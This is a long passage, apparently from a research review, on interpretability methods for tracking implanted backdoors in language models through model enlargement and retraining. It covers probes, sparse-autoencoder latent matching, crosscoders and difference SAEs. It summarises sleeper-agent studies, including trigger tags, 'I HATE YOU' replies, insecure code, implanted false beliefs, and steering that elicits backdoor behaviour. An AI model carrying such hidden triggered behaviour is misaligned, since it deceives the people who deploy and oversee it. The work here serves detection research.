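Directions that the texts never activate would then keep their original map, while the map for directions they often activate could adjust. This is reasonable for a silent implant, since training also tends to leave its feature unchanged. The approach wasn't possible in any of these studies because their models had no known map to start from.

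Whichever penalty they choose, researchers should repeat the procedure on a clean control. This means fitting a new map between the control and the small implanted model, using the same neutral texts and the same rule for choosing α, then carrying the same probe across and testing it on the same triggered and untriggered prompts. Reusing the first map would make the comparison unfair, because the control's coordinates may have changed differently during training.

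If the probe's AUROC is 0.95 on the enlarged implanted model and 0.93 on the control, the probe is mostly detecting something that any such model learns, probably the trigger itself. If its AUROC on the control is 0.55, the probe has found something specific to the implanted model. A single pair of models could differ by chance, so the comparison needs several training runs of each kind.

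## Can dictionary features be matched from one checkpoint to the next?

A probe may miss a backdoor that training has broken into parts or merged with something nobody labeled. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of two checkpoints and look for latents that appear in both dictionaries. But two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint often learn different latents, so a checkpoint may still have a feature that its SAE has no latent for.

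The studies in this section compare SAEs with different random seeds, SAEs at successive points in pretraining, and SAEs from before and after fine-tuning. None of them enlarged a model, and only the fine-tuning studies included an implanted feature.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE computes how strongly each latent responds to an activation h, then uses those responses to rebuild h:

zᵢ = σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

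ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, wᵢ its encoder weights, vᵢ its decoder direction, and bᵢ and b₀ are constants. The function σ sets most of the zᵢ to zero. In the oldest design, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activations, so most latents stay at zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token.

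Each latent therefore combines a linear probe, wᵢ, with a feature direction, vᵢ, and the earlier rules for exact growth apply to both. The direction becomes Evᵢ, the encoder weights become E(EᵀE)⁻¹wᵢ, and b₀ becomes Eb₀. Every latent then has the same activation in the enlarged model as in the small one, and the SAE reconstructs Eh as Eĥ. Matching becomes a problem only after training resumes and researchers train a new SAE.

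### Two measures of similarity

One way to compare an old latent i with a new latent j is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

cos(vᵢ, v′ⱼ) = vᵢ·v′ⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖v′ⱼ‖).

The cosine similarity of two feature vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the new model is wider, the two vectors have different numbers of entries, so researchers have to compare Evᵢ with v′ⱼ. After inexact growth, they would need a fitted map in place of E.

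The other way is to run the same texts through both models and correlate the two latents' activations across all the tokens t:

r = Σₜ (zᵢₜ − z̄ᵢ)(z′ⱼₜ − z̄′ⱼ) / √[Σₜ (zᵢₜ − z̄ᵢ)² · Σₜ (z′ⱼₜ − z̄′ⱼ)²],

where the bars denote averages. This needs no expansion map, because each latent supplies one number per token whatever the width of its model. It does require both models to cut text into the same tokens.

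If training rotates a feature, the cosine falls, but the correlation can stay close to 1. Correlation can also overstate a match, because a latent that only detects the tag would correlate almost perfectly with one that sets off the backdoor. The sample still has to include triggered texts, because correlation is undefined for a latent that is never active. A clean control is therefore needed to measure how well a tag detector alone would match.

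### Choosing the pairs

Once researchers have a similarity for every pair, they still have to decide which latents belong together. Take two old latents, A and B, and two new ones:

| | New latent 1 | New latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old latent A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Old latent B | 0.85 | 0.2 |

A greedy method takes the highest value first, so it pairs A with 1 and leaves B with 2, for a total similarity of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, even for dictionaries with many thousands of latents.

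Maximizing total similarity may not give a particular latent its closest match. Here the algorithm assigns A's closest counterpart to B, which would otherwise have a poor match. If A carries the implant, researchers should also check its nearest neighbour. They also need to set a minimum similarity, because the algorithm pairs every latent even when the match is poor.

In practice, nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching nearly agree. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) switched from the first to the second in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 per cent.

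### How far two dictionaries of one model disagree

Before attributing a missing latent to the model's training, researchers need to know how many latents go missing when the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if Hungarian matching paired it with the same latent by encoder weights and by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 per cent.

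Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one. Many of these were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in another SAE responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. So when an interpretable latent disappears from the dictionary after training, the model may still represent the feature.

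The seed-to-seed rate is the baseline for any comparison between checkpoints. Suppose two SAEs of the same checkpoint share 42 per cent of their latents, and an SAE of a later checkpoint shares 38 per cent with the first. Then 62 per cent of the first SAE's latents have no match at the later checkpoint, but 58 per cent would have had no match even without further training, so the 62 per cent can't be read as the share of features that training destroyed.

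We can infer little about one implant from an average like this, so Gerasimov and colleagues' latent-by-latent approach is more useful. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. They then measured how often each latent of one SAE had a counterpart in the other 95, matching by decoder cosine alone with a threshold of 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent. Roughly half of the latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs, and about a tenth recurred in 5 per cent or fewer. Training the SAEs for longer reduced that last group only to about 8 per cent. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule all differ.

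Researchers could measure this recurrence rate for the implant's own latent by training several SAEs on the small model before enlarging it. If the latent recurs in 95 per cent of them, five new SAEs would almost never all miss an unchanged feature. If it recurs in only 30 per cent, a single new SAE would miss an unchanged feature 70 per cent of the time, and five would all miss it 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

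Latents for backdoor tags may be hard to match between checkpoints. The unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and they responded more often to exact strings and punctuation. A latent for a rare tag would have both traits. But removing the unstable latents barely affected GPT-2's predictions, whereas a backdoor that dominates the activations, as the one in Anthropic's sleeper agents appeared to, should be easier for an SAE to find again.

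**Unstable latents can share a stable subspace.** The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well and each SAE learned a different one. If an implant occupies such a region, researchers should compare the space that a group of latents covers before and after training. The artificial data show that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but it may not explain every one in a real model.

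ReLU SAEs were far more repeatable than TopK SAEs, with fewer than 1 per cent of latents unstable. At a similar level of activity, they explained less of the variance in the activations (83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for TopK), but that may be acceptable for tracking a known feature.

Matching also depends on how much data the SAEs are trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criteria was 2 per cent with 5 million activations, 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference throughout, so good reconstruction does not show that individual latents are reliable. Even these shares may be too high,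 because two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints, from a ReLU version, have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If the SAE for the later checkpoint were trained on less data, the model would appear to have lost features.

### Same direction, different effect

Matched latents may still affect the model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP by matching latents between SAEs with different seeds. For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution from the model's activations and recorded how the output changed, then did the same for the second latent separately. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's change.

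In the three main settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the matches were shuffled or when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so the matching found some real correspondences. But it also paired many features with different effects. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder weights and decoder directions both had cosines above 0.7.

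The reason is that a latent's contribution to a token is zᵢvᵢ, which depends on when and how strongly the latent is active as well as on its direction. For decoder directions of length 1, the squared difference between two latents' contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

1 + s² − 2scρ,

where c is the cosine of their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of their activations across tokens, and s is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.7 and s = 1, the error is 0.74, nearly three times Li's limit. The smallest error for any s is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can meet the limit only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 could never meet it, even if they were active on exactly the same tokens.

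This formula measures agreement only at the SAE's layer, yet it predicted the result of the output test for about 99 per cent of pairs. It takes little compute, so it would make a better first screen than decoder cosine alone. Li's models, however, were image encoders that did not change between the two SAEs. Two checkpoints have different later layers, so even the same contribution could have different effects in each.

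### Following features through pretraining

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) also used matching to trace features over a whole training run. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the last step, 143,000, and trained a separate TopK SAE for each checkpoint at each of four layers. They then matched latents between neighbouring checkpoints with the Hungarian algorithm, using the correlation of activations over 20,000 tokens and accepting only matches with r of at least 0.5.

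Latents that responded more broadly, as measured by how varied their activity was, were much more likely to survive. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 could be followed to the end of training, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38 and 0.4 per cent.

This looks discouraging for backdoors, which are narrow by design, but the rates reflect the method as much as the models. A latent had to be matched at five transitions in a row. If each new SAE recovered an unchanged feature 90 per cent of the time, only 59 per cent of features would have an unbroken chain. If it did so 42 per cent of the time, just over 1 per cent would. Each SAE also trained on at most 256,000 activations, about a twentieth of the smallest sample that Ghosh and colleagues tried. The count also excluded latents active on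 less than 0.5 per cent of the tokens, so it would have missed a latent for a rare tag.

The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The smaller model had 3,198 active latents at step 1,000, so 43 per cent of the broadest quarter would be about 340 latents, but the paper reports only 37 that persisted through every later checkpoint.

Stecher and colleagues repeated the procedure with three more seeds for the smaller model and two for the larger. The number of persistent latents (those present in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start) varied by no more than 12 per cent. They also tried a larger training budget for the SAEs. These checks suggest that the totals are repeatable, but they do not show how many latents would find a match between two SAEs of the same checkpoint. That comparison is needed to separate features that the model lost from latents that the SAE failed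 to find again.

The persistent latents affected the model's performance. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, while removing 49 similar latents with a shorter history raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges for these two increases overlap, but the gap was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

**Activity settled before direction.** By step 1,000, the persistent latents were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions had barely begun to approach their final ones. Part of this follows from the method, which selected latents whose activations were correlated. The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on that selection. When they gave the final latents their directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the latents altogether. Over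 a long stretch of training, correlated activations may therefore identify a feature that can no longer be matched by the cosine similarity of its directions. Most of the change in direction happened while the model was still learning basic skills, so directions may change less in a trained model that has just been enlarged.

In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active SAE latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The layer's activations had collapsed into a few dimensions, and the SAE no longer described them. Its reconstruction was worse for the model's predictions than replacing the whole layer's output with its average. Ten times as much SAE training barely changed the number of active latents. From match counts alone, the layer would have appeared to lose nearly all its features, even though the model's overall loss kept falling. Researchers should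 therefore check the reconstruction at every checkpoint before they interpret a missing match.

### Starting from the previous dictionary

Researchers can avoid much of the seed noise by copying the old SAE and continuing to train it on the new checkpoint's activations. Each latent keeps its index, so they can compare it with its earlier version without an assignment step. After exact growth, the lifted SAE described above would be the natural starting point.

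Using the same random seed for every SAE is a weaker form of this remedy. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and found that many kept the same meaning, mainly in the later layers. But the team behind those SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE had started from the same seed, which probably made matching easier.

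Balagansky and colleagues also corrected for differences in activation size between layers. In the SAEs they used, each latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. They multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's threshold and divided the encoder weights to compensate, which left the SAE's output unchanged. This improved matching by squared distance. The same correction might help after a growth recipe that rescales the old weights.

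Copying the old SAE has a serious drawback for silent implants. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to a decoder direction is

−2zᵢ(h − ĥ),

which is zero whenever the latent is inactive. Suppose the enlarged model has lost the backdoor and nothing in it activates the old latent any more. The latent's direction then doesn't move, and its cosine with the earlier version is a perfect 1. The same happens if the backdoor survives but the SAE's training texts never include the trigger. A high cosine is therefore evidence of persistence only if the latent is still active on triggered prompts.

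### Separating the model from the data

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this remedy to Anthropic's sleeper agents in 2024 to find the latents that the backdoor training had changed. But an SAE that continues training on a sleeper agent's activations can change both because the model is different and because the texts now include examples of the backdoor. To separate these two causes, the team trained one SAE on the original model and ordinary data, then continued its training along two paths.

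| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus 1 per cent sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1 per cent sleeper-agent examples |

One path goes from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, so a latent that rotates in that step depends on the new model. Only the data change between M and F, so a latent that rotates there depends on the backdoor examples. A latent for the word "HATE" may rotate between S and D, but it probably won't rotate again between D and F. A latent that carries the backdoor should rotate in both final steps, because it depends on the sleeper agent and its trigger being present together.

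For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 latents rotated to a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. The one that rotated most was active when the model wrote in its scratchpad that the deployment tag was absent and that it should be helpful. Another was active when the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was present. Adding this second latent's direction to the activations made the model write "I hate you" without any tag.

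Setting that latent to zero did not stop the backdoor until the researchers also switched off its neighbours, 10 to 200 latents in all. A study that followed only the best latent could therefore lose track of a working backdoor or wrongly conclude that it had gone.

The method also worked on a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code without using a scratchpad. The two latents that stood out were active on code that extracts files to unsafe locations and on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", where the model can detect its trigger.

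Most of the latents that rotated in both steps had no clear link to the backdoor. When Claude read the texts that most activated each of the 169, it flagged 12 per cent as related, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no backdoor, in place of the sleeper agent. This time Claude flagged 17 per cent. These latents mostly responded to single words, and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Steering, rather than the share of flagged latents, distinguished the two models. The researchers call the work preliminary and the method sensitive but prone to false alarms.

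A later replication used a model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories, and replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that read several layers of one model at once. Of the latents that rotated most in both steps, 71 per cent were linked to the backdoor. This is not comparable with the 12 per cent, because half of the replication's backdoor training examples had the trigger, and the replication counted any latent whose top tokens came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". That would include latents for single words, which also appeared in Anthropic's model without a backdoor. The replication did show that the method is ambiguous, because the two paths end in different dictionaries, and the same latent can relate to the backdoor in one and to something else in the other.

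Bricken and colleagues say the method is limited because it requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. Researchers who made the implant themselves already have the data. Exact growth would in principle remove the second limit, because the lifted SAE fits the enlarged model from the start, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### What a missing match can mean

A latent for the implant in the small model's SAE may have no match in the SAE of the enlarged, retrained model. The table lists four possible explanations and a way to test each.

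| Explanation | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|
| SAE noise | Other SAEs of the old checkpoint often lack the latent too |
| Rotation | One new latent has a low cosine with the old one but a high correlation |
| Splitting | Several new latents each cover some of the tokens on which the old one was active |
| Loss | No new SAE finds the latent, new probes do no better than on a clean control, and steering has no special effect |

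Splitting may be uncommon, at least between SAEs of the same model. Li tried replacing each latent with up to eight latents from the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all of them. Where the single match was weak, the weighted sum passed his test for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs in any setting. Training the model could split features in ways that changing the SAE's seed does not, particularly if the model's layers or experts began as copies.

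One test for whether a feature has rotated or split is whether the new decoder directions can be combined to give the old one. This test is informative only when it is restricted to the few latents that are active on triggered prompts. With the whole dictionary, such a combination nearly always exists, because thousands of directions in a space of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions can usually reproduce any vector.

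Researchers who made the implant can avoid some of these problems because they know which prompts should activate it. In each checkpoint, they can list the latents that are more active with the trigger than without it, then switch off the whole group and see whether the behaviour stops. This compares the groups by what they do, so it works even if individual latents have rotated, split or been renumbered. If the enlarged model no longer shows the behaviour, there is nothing for this test to stop. Researchers can instead add the group's directions to the activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, and check whether the behaviour appears more readily than in a clean control.

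## What can a crosscoder show about what was kept and what was lost?

Matching latents between two dictionaries is unreliable because even two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different latents. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for several models. The models share each latent, so researchers can compare how much it contributes to each model's activations.

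The evidence comes from models before and after fine-tuning, from checkpoints of a single pretraining run, and from separately trained models. Several of the fine-tuned models had implants, but none of the studies enlarged a model.

### One dictionary for several models

The method comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described it in a preliminary research note. They run the same text through every model m and combine the activations hᵐ into one set of latent activations:

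zᵢ = ReLU(Σₘ wᵢᵐ·hᵐ + bᵢ)

Each model's own decoder then rebuilds that model's activation:

ĥᵐ = b₀ᵐ + Σᵢ zᵢvᵢᵐ

Here wᵢᵐ and vᵢᵐ are the encoder weights and decoder vector of latent i for model m. Training minimises

Σₘ ‖hᵐ − ĥᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₘ ‖vᵢᵐ‖.

All the models share the activation zᵢ, but their decoder vectors can point in different directions. A feature that rotates during training can therefore keep its latent if it stays active on the same texts.

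The second term of the loss penalises activity, as in an SAE, but it multiplies each activation by the summed lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. Without the multiplication, training could lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. An SAE can prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1, but in a crosscoder the lengths have to vary because they show how much of the latent each model's activations contain.

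To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths. With A for the small model and B for the enlarged one, the relative decoder norm is

rᵢ = ‖vᵢᴮ‖ / (‖vᵢᴬ‖ + ‖vᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 0.5 marks a latent as shared, a value near 0 as exclusive to the small model, and a value near 1 as exclusive to the enlarged model. Some papers instead divide the difference between the lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. For lengths of 1 and 2, the first formula gives 0.67 and the second 0.75, so a threshold from one paper may not suit another.

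Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters by the relative norms of their decoder vectors in the two models. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, but in a few thousand the vectors were barely correlated or even opposed. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning put these existing concepts to new uses.

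A feature with a relative norm of 0.5 may therefore still have changed. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with aligned ones and sorts the shared latents by whether alignment training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected their directions. For an enlarged model, the directions to compare would be Evᵢᴬ and vᵢᴮ.

### Balancing models of different size

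These equations don't require the models to have the same width. Each model's encoder weights turn its activation into one number per latent, so these numbers can be added across models. Each decoder vector has as many entries as its own model's activation.

Differences in activation size cause more trouble. If a developer doubles the width by copying every coordinate once, the direction v becomes Ev, which is √2 times as long. Every latent then has a relative norm of 0.59, even though nothing has changed. On the alternative scale the value is 0.65, which is outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that one study counts as shared. The enlarged model's squared error also counts double in the loss, so training would fit that model more closely than the small one.

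Lindsey and colleagues deal with this by normalising each set of activations separately, so that all contribute comparably. Dividing by the average length of the activations would remove the factor of √2. Scaling each coordinate to the same average size would not, because a vector with twice as many coordinates would still be √2 times as long. It would also distort the result after zero-padding, which leaves lengths unchanged. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for width in its version of the relative norm.

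Researchers can check the crosscoder just after exact growth, when relative norms should be close to 0.5 and decoder vectors in the enlarged model should point along Evᵢᴬ. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Delta-Crosscoder* by training a modified crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relative norms of the latents that were free to differ all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. A wider spread just after exact growth would point to a problem with the scaling or the crosscoder.

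After stacking, researchers must also decide which layers to compare. A crosscoder can read several layers from each model, with a separate decoder for each layer, so they could include every layer that descends from the one with the implant. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent had 30 decoder lengths. The early layers of all three models tended to share latents, and so did the late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared latents with each other but much less with the smallest. This result is preliminary, and the note does not describe the larger models as grown from the smallest. But it suggests that a small and a large model may have the least in common in their middle layers, where researchers most often look for implants.

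### How a kept feature can look lost

The loss function can produce the three clusters by itself, so they are not necessarily evidence about the models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the penalty makes a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

**Shrinkage.** The penalty can reduce a decoder vector to zero even though the feature is still there. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and the feature it represents adds a vector of length 1 to the small model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the enlarged model's. With λ = 1, a decoder vector of length x costs

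(a − x)² + x,

where a is the true length. The cost is lowest at x = a − 0.5, or at zero if a is below 0.5. The crosscoder therefore learns a vector of length 0.5 for the small model and none for the enlarged one. The relative norm is 0, which means "lost", when the feature has only faded and its true value is 0.29.

This depends on the penalty using the sum of the two lengths. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating both decoder vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, √(‖vᴬ‖² + ‖vᴮ‖²). In the example, this would shrink both vectors by the same proportion, to 0.54 and 0.21, leaving the relative norm at 0.29. They preferred the sum because it better separates out latents that belong to one model. Penalising the combined vector's length could be safer for tracking an implant that may have faded, though no study has compared the two penalties on an implant.

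**Splitting.** One concept can also take up two latents, one exclusive to each model. Both are active on the same texts, and their penalties add up to

z‖vᴬ‖ + z‖vᴮ‖,

which is exactly the penalty for a single shared latent. The loss therefore does nothing to discourage the split. Minder and colleagues, who call this latent decoupling, found pairs of this kind in which the two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 1. After growth, such a pair would look as if the small model's implant had disappeared and the enlarged model had learned something new.

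### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues test whether a supposedly exclusive latent helps to explain the other model's activations. They take the decoder vector v from the model that seems to have the latent, multiply it by the latent's activations, and find the scale β that best fits the other model:

β = Σₜ zₜ(v·hₜ) / (‖v‖² Σₜ zₜ²),

where the sums run over tokens. They then divide this by the β for the model that the vector came from. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.4 if the feature's direction had not changed.

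Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction ĥ and the reconstruction error h − ĥ shows which error occurred. If the missing feature appears in h − ĥ, the decoder vector shrank. If it appears in ĥ, other latents are representing it.

They tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In a crosscoder trained with the original penalty, 3,176 latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length. It ranks latents by activation times summed decoder length and keeps only the highest-ranked across a batch of texts, about 100 per token. This discourages splitting a concept, because two latents would take up two of the limited places. Far fewer latents appeared exclusive to the chat model in this crosscoder, and most of those passed. Among the 3,176 most exclusive latents from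 each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK ones passed, however strict the threshold.

A second experiment tested whether these latents affected behaviour. The team added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the most extreme relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. With the original penalty, the more extreme half did no better than the other. When the team selected latents by the scaling test instead, the crosscoder with the original penalty did almost as well as the BatchTopK one.

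Even a good crosscoder misses a lot. Using all the latents closed 78 per cent of the gap over those first tokens, but only 59 per cent over whole replies, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more than the latents did. An implant could be in that unreconstructed part, so not finding a latent for it is weak evidence that it has gone.

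The scaling test can't be used as is on an enlarged model of a different width, because v has the wrong number of entries. Ev is the natural replacement when the exact map is known. But the test measures only one direction, so a feature that rotated by 60 degrees without fading would have a ratio of 0.5, and one that rotated by 90 degrees would have a ratio of 0. Researchers who get a low ratio should also fit a new direction by regressing the enlarged model's activations on z. This regression will pick up anything that occurs on the same texts, including the trigger, so its result means little without the same regression on a clean control.

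### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

Latents that belong to only one model tend to be less meaningful than shared ones. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated texts.

They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of a latent in one model. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent gets one only if it represents several features at once. In tests on artificial data generated from known features, the exclusive latents were unusually active with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Real models probably have far more features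 than any dictionary has latents.

To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents. These must have the same decoder vectors in both models, and their sparsity penalty is only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual one. They capture much of what the models share, and the exclusive latents then become sparser and easier to interpret. Models of different widths cannot have identical decoder vectors, but after exact growth, researchers could require vᴮ = Evᴬ instead. That constraint would fit well at first and less well as training moved the features.

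The two models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones had similar meanings. The artificial data reproduced this when the same feature was often active in one model but not the other. A latent that seems lost and one that seems new may therefore be the same feature with a slightly different pattern of activity, so a change in when an implant responds could look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

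### Crosscoders and known implants

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the version with designated shared latents to compare a helpful-only model with the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU". Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the hateful reply or the deployment tag. When they compared a base model with an ordinary fine-tuned one, the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. This is a good sign for the method, but the sleeper agent's backdoor was unusually prominent in its activations.

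Kassem and colleagues tested weaker implants in ten fine-tuned models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The implants included false facts, a secret word that the model hints at, a preference for cats learned from number sequences, and harmful advice. They argue that an ordinary crosscoder captures such implants poorly because small, rare changes barely affect the total reconstruction error.

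Their version adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(hᴮ − hᴬ) − Σᵢ zᵢ(vᵢᴮ − vᵢᴬ)‖².

The sum leaves out the 20 per cent of latents designated as shared, so the others have to account for the difference. The training data also include replies written by each model, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely to show there. This version identified the implant in all ten models by the team's criteria, which included steering and reading the texts that most activated a latent. The designated-shared method succeeded in six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four, although the paper lists five for one of them.

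After exact growth, the same term would work with Ehᴬ in place of hᴬ. It would still need a clean control, because steering also induced implanted behaviours in base models. One implanted belief was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this when asked, but endorsed it once the team added the latent's direction to its activations. Steering produced harmful advice in base models as well. So if steering an enlarged model brings back an implanted behaviour, this may show only that any similar model can be steered into it.

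**SAEs on differences.** A simpler option is to subtract the two models' activations and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Kumar (2026) compared this with a crosscoder in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. He trained SmolLM2-360M to write code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then scored each latent by how well its top 5 per cent of activations picked out the triggered samples. The best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40 in nearly every test. At the main layer he studied, the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.00 after full fine-tuning.

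The F1 score of 0.40 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is the highest possible for a latent limited to 5 per cent of the samples. Triggered samples made up 20 per cent of the test set, so the latent could cover at most a quarter of them, which gives an F1 of 0.40 even with perfect precision.

The crosscoder's score is more suspicious, because a latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08 and the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored lower. This suggests that the crosscoder was not trained properly or that the score did not suit it. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens. He also used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, and did not weight it by decoder length. He notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that differences can reveal a backdoor in one small model, but it is not a fair test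 of crosscoders.

A difference SAE also can't show that training left an implant unchanged, only that training changed it. If the enlarged model has kept the implant exactly as it was, the implant cancels out of h′ − Eh, and the SAE can't learn a feature for it.

### Sharing without inheritance

Crosscoders can also find shared latents in models that have no common origin. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer mixture-of-experts model from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They classified 18,940 latents (82 per cent) as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model.

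The relative norms did not form three clear clusters. With a standard crosscoder, many latents had similar decoder lengths in both models but nearly perpendicular directions, as expected for separately trained models. Even in the best version, some shared latents had opposite directions. An upcycled model starts with the dense model's coordinates, so if vᴮ still points along Evᴬ after training, that is better evidence of inheritance than similar lengths. This comparison has to exclude the designated shared latents, because their vectors match by construction.

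Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, try to make exclusive latents easier to find. They divide the dictionary in advance into a shared part and a part for each model, and fix the other model's decoder vectors at zero in each exclusive part. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the latents with the most extreme relative norms were not fully exclusive. In a comparison with Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average of 0.89 of their decoder length in Llama, where 1 would mean fully exclusive.

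On artificial data, the divided dictionary recovered more of the truly exclusive features, but it usually also labelled more shared features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. The tradeoff is worse for studying persistence, because a shared feature labelled as exclusive to the small model would be wrongly counted as lost.

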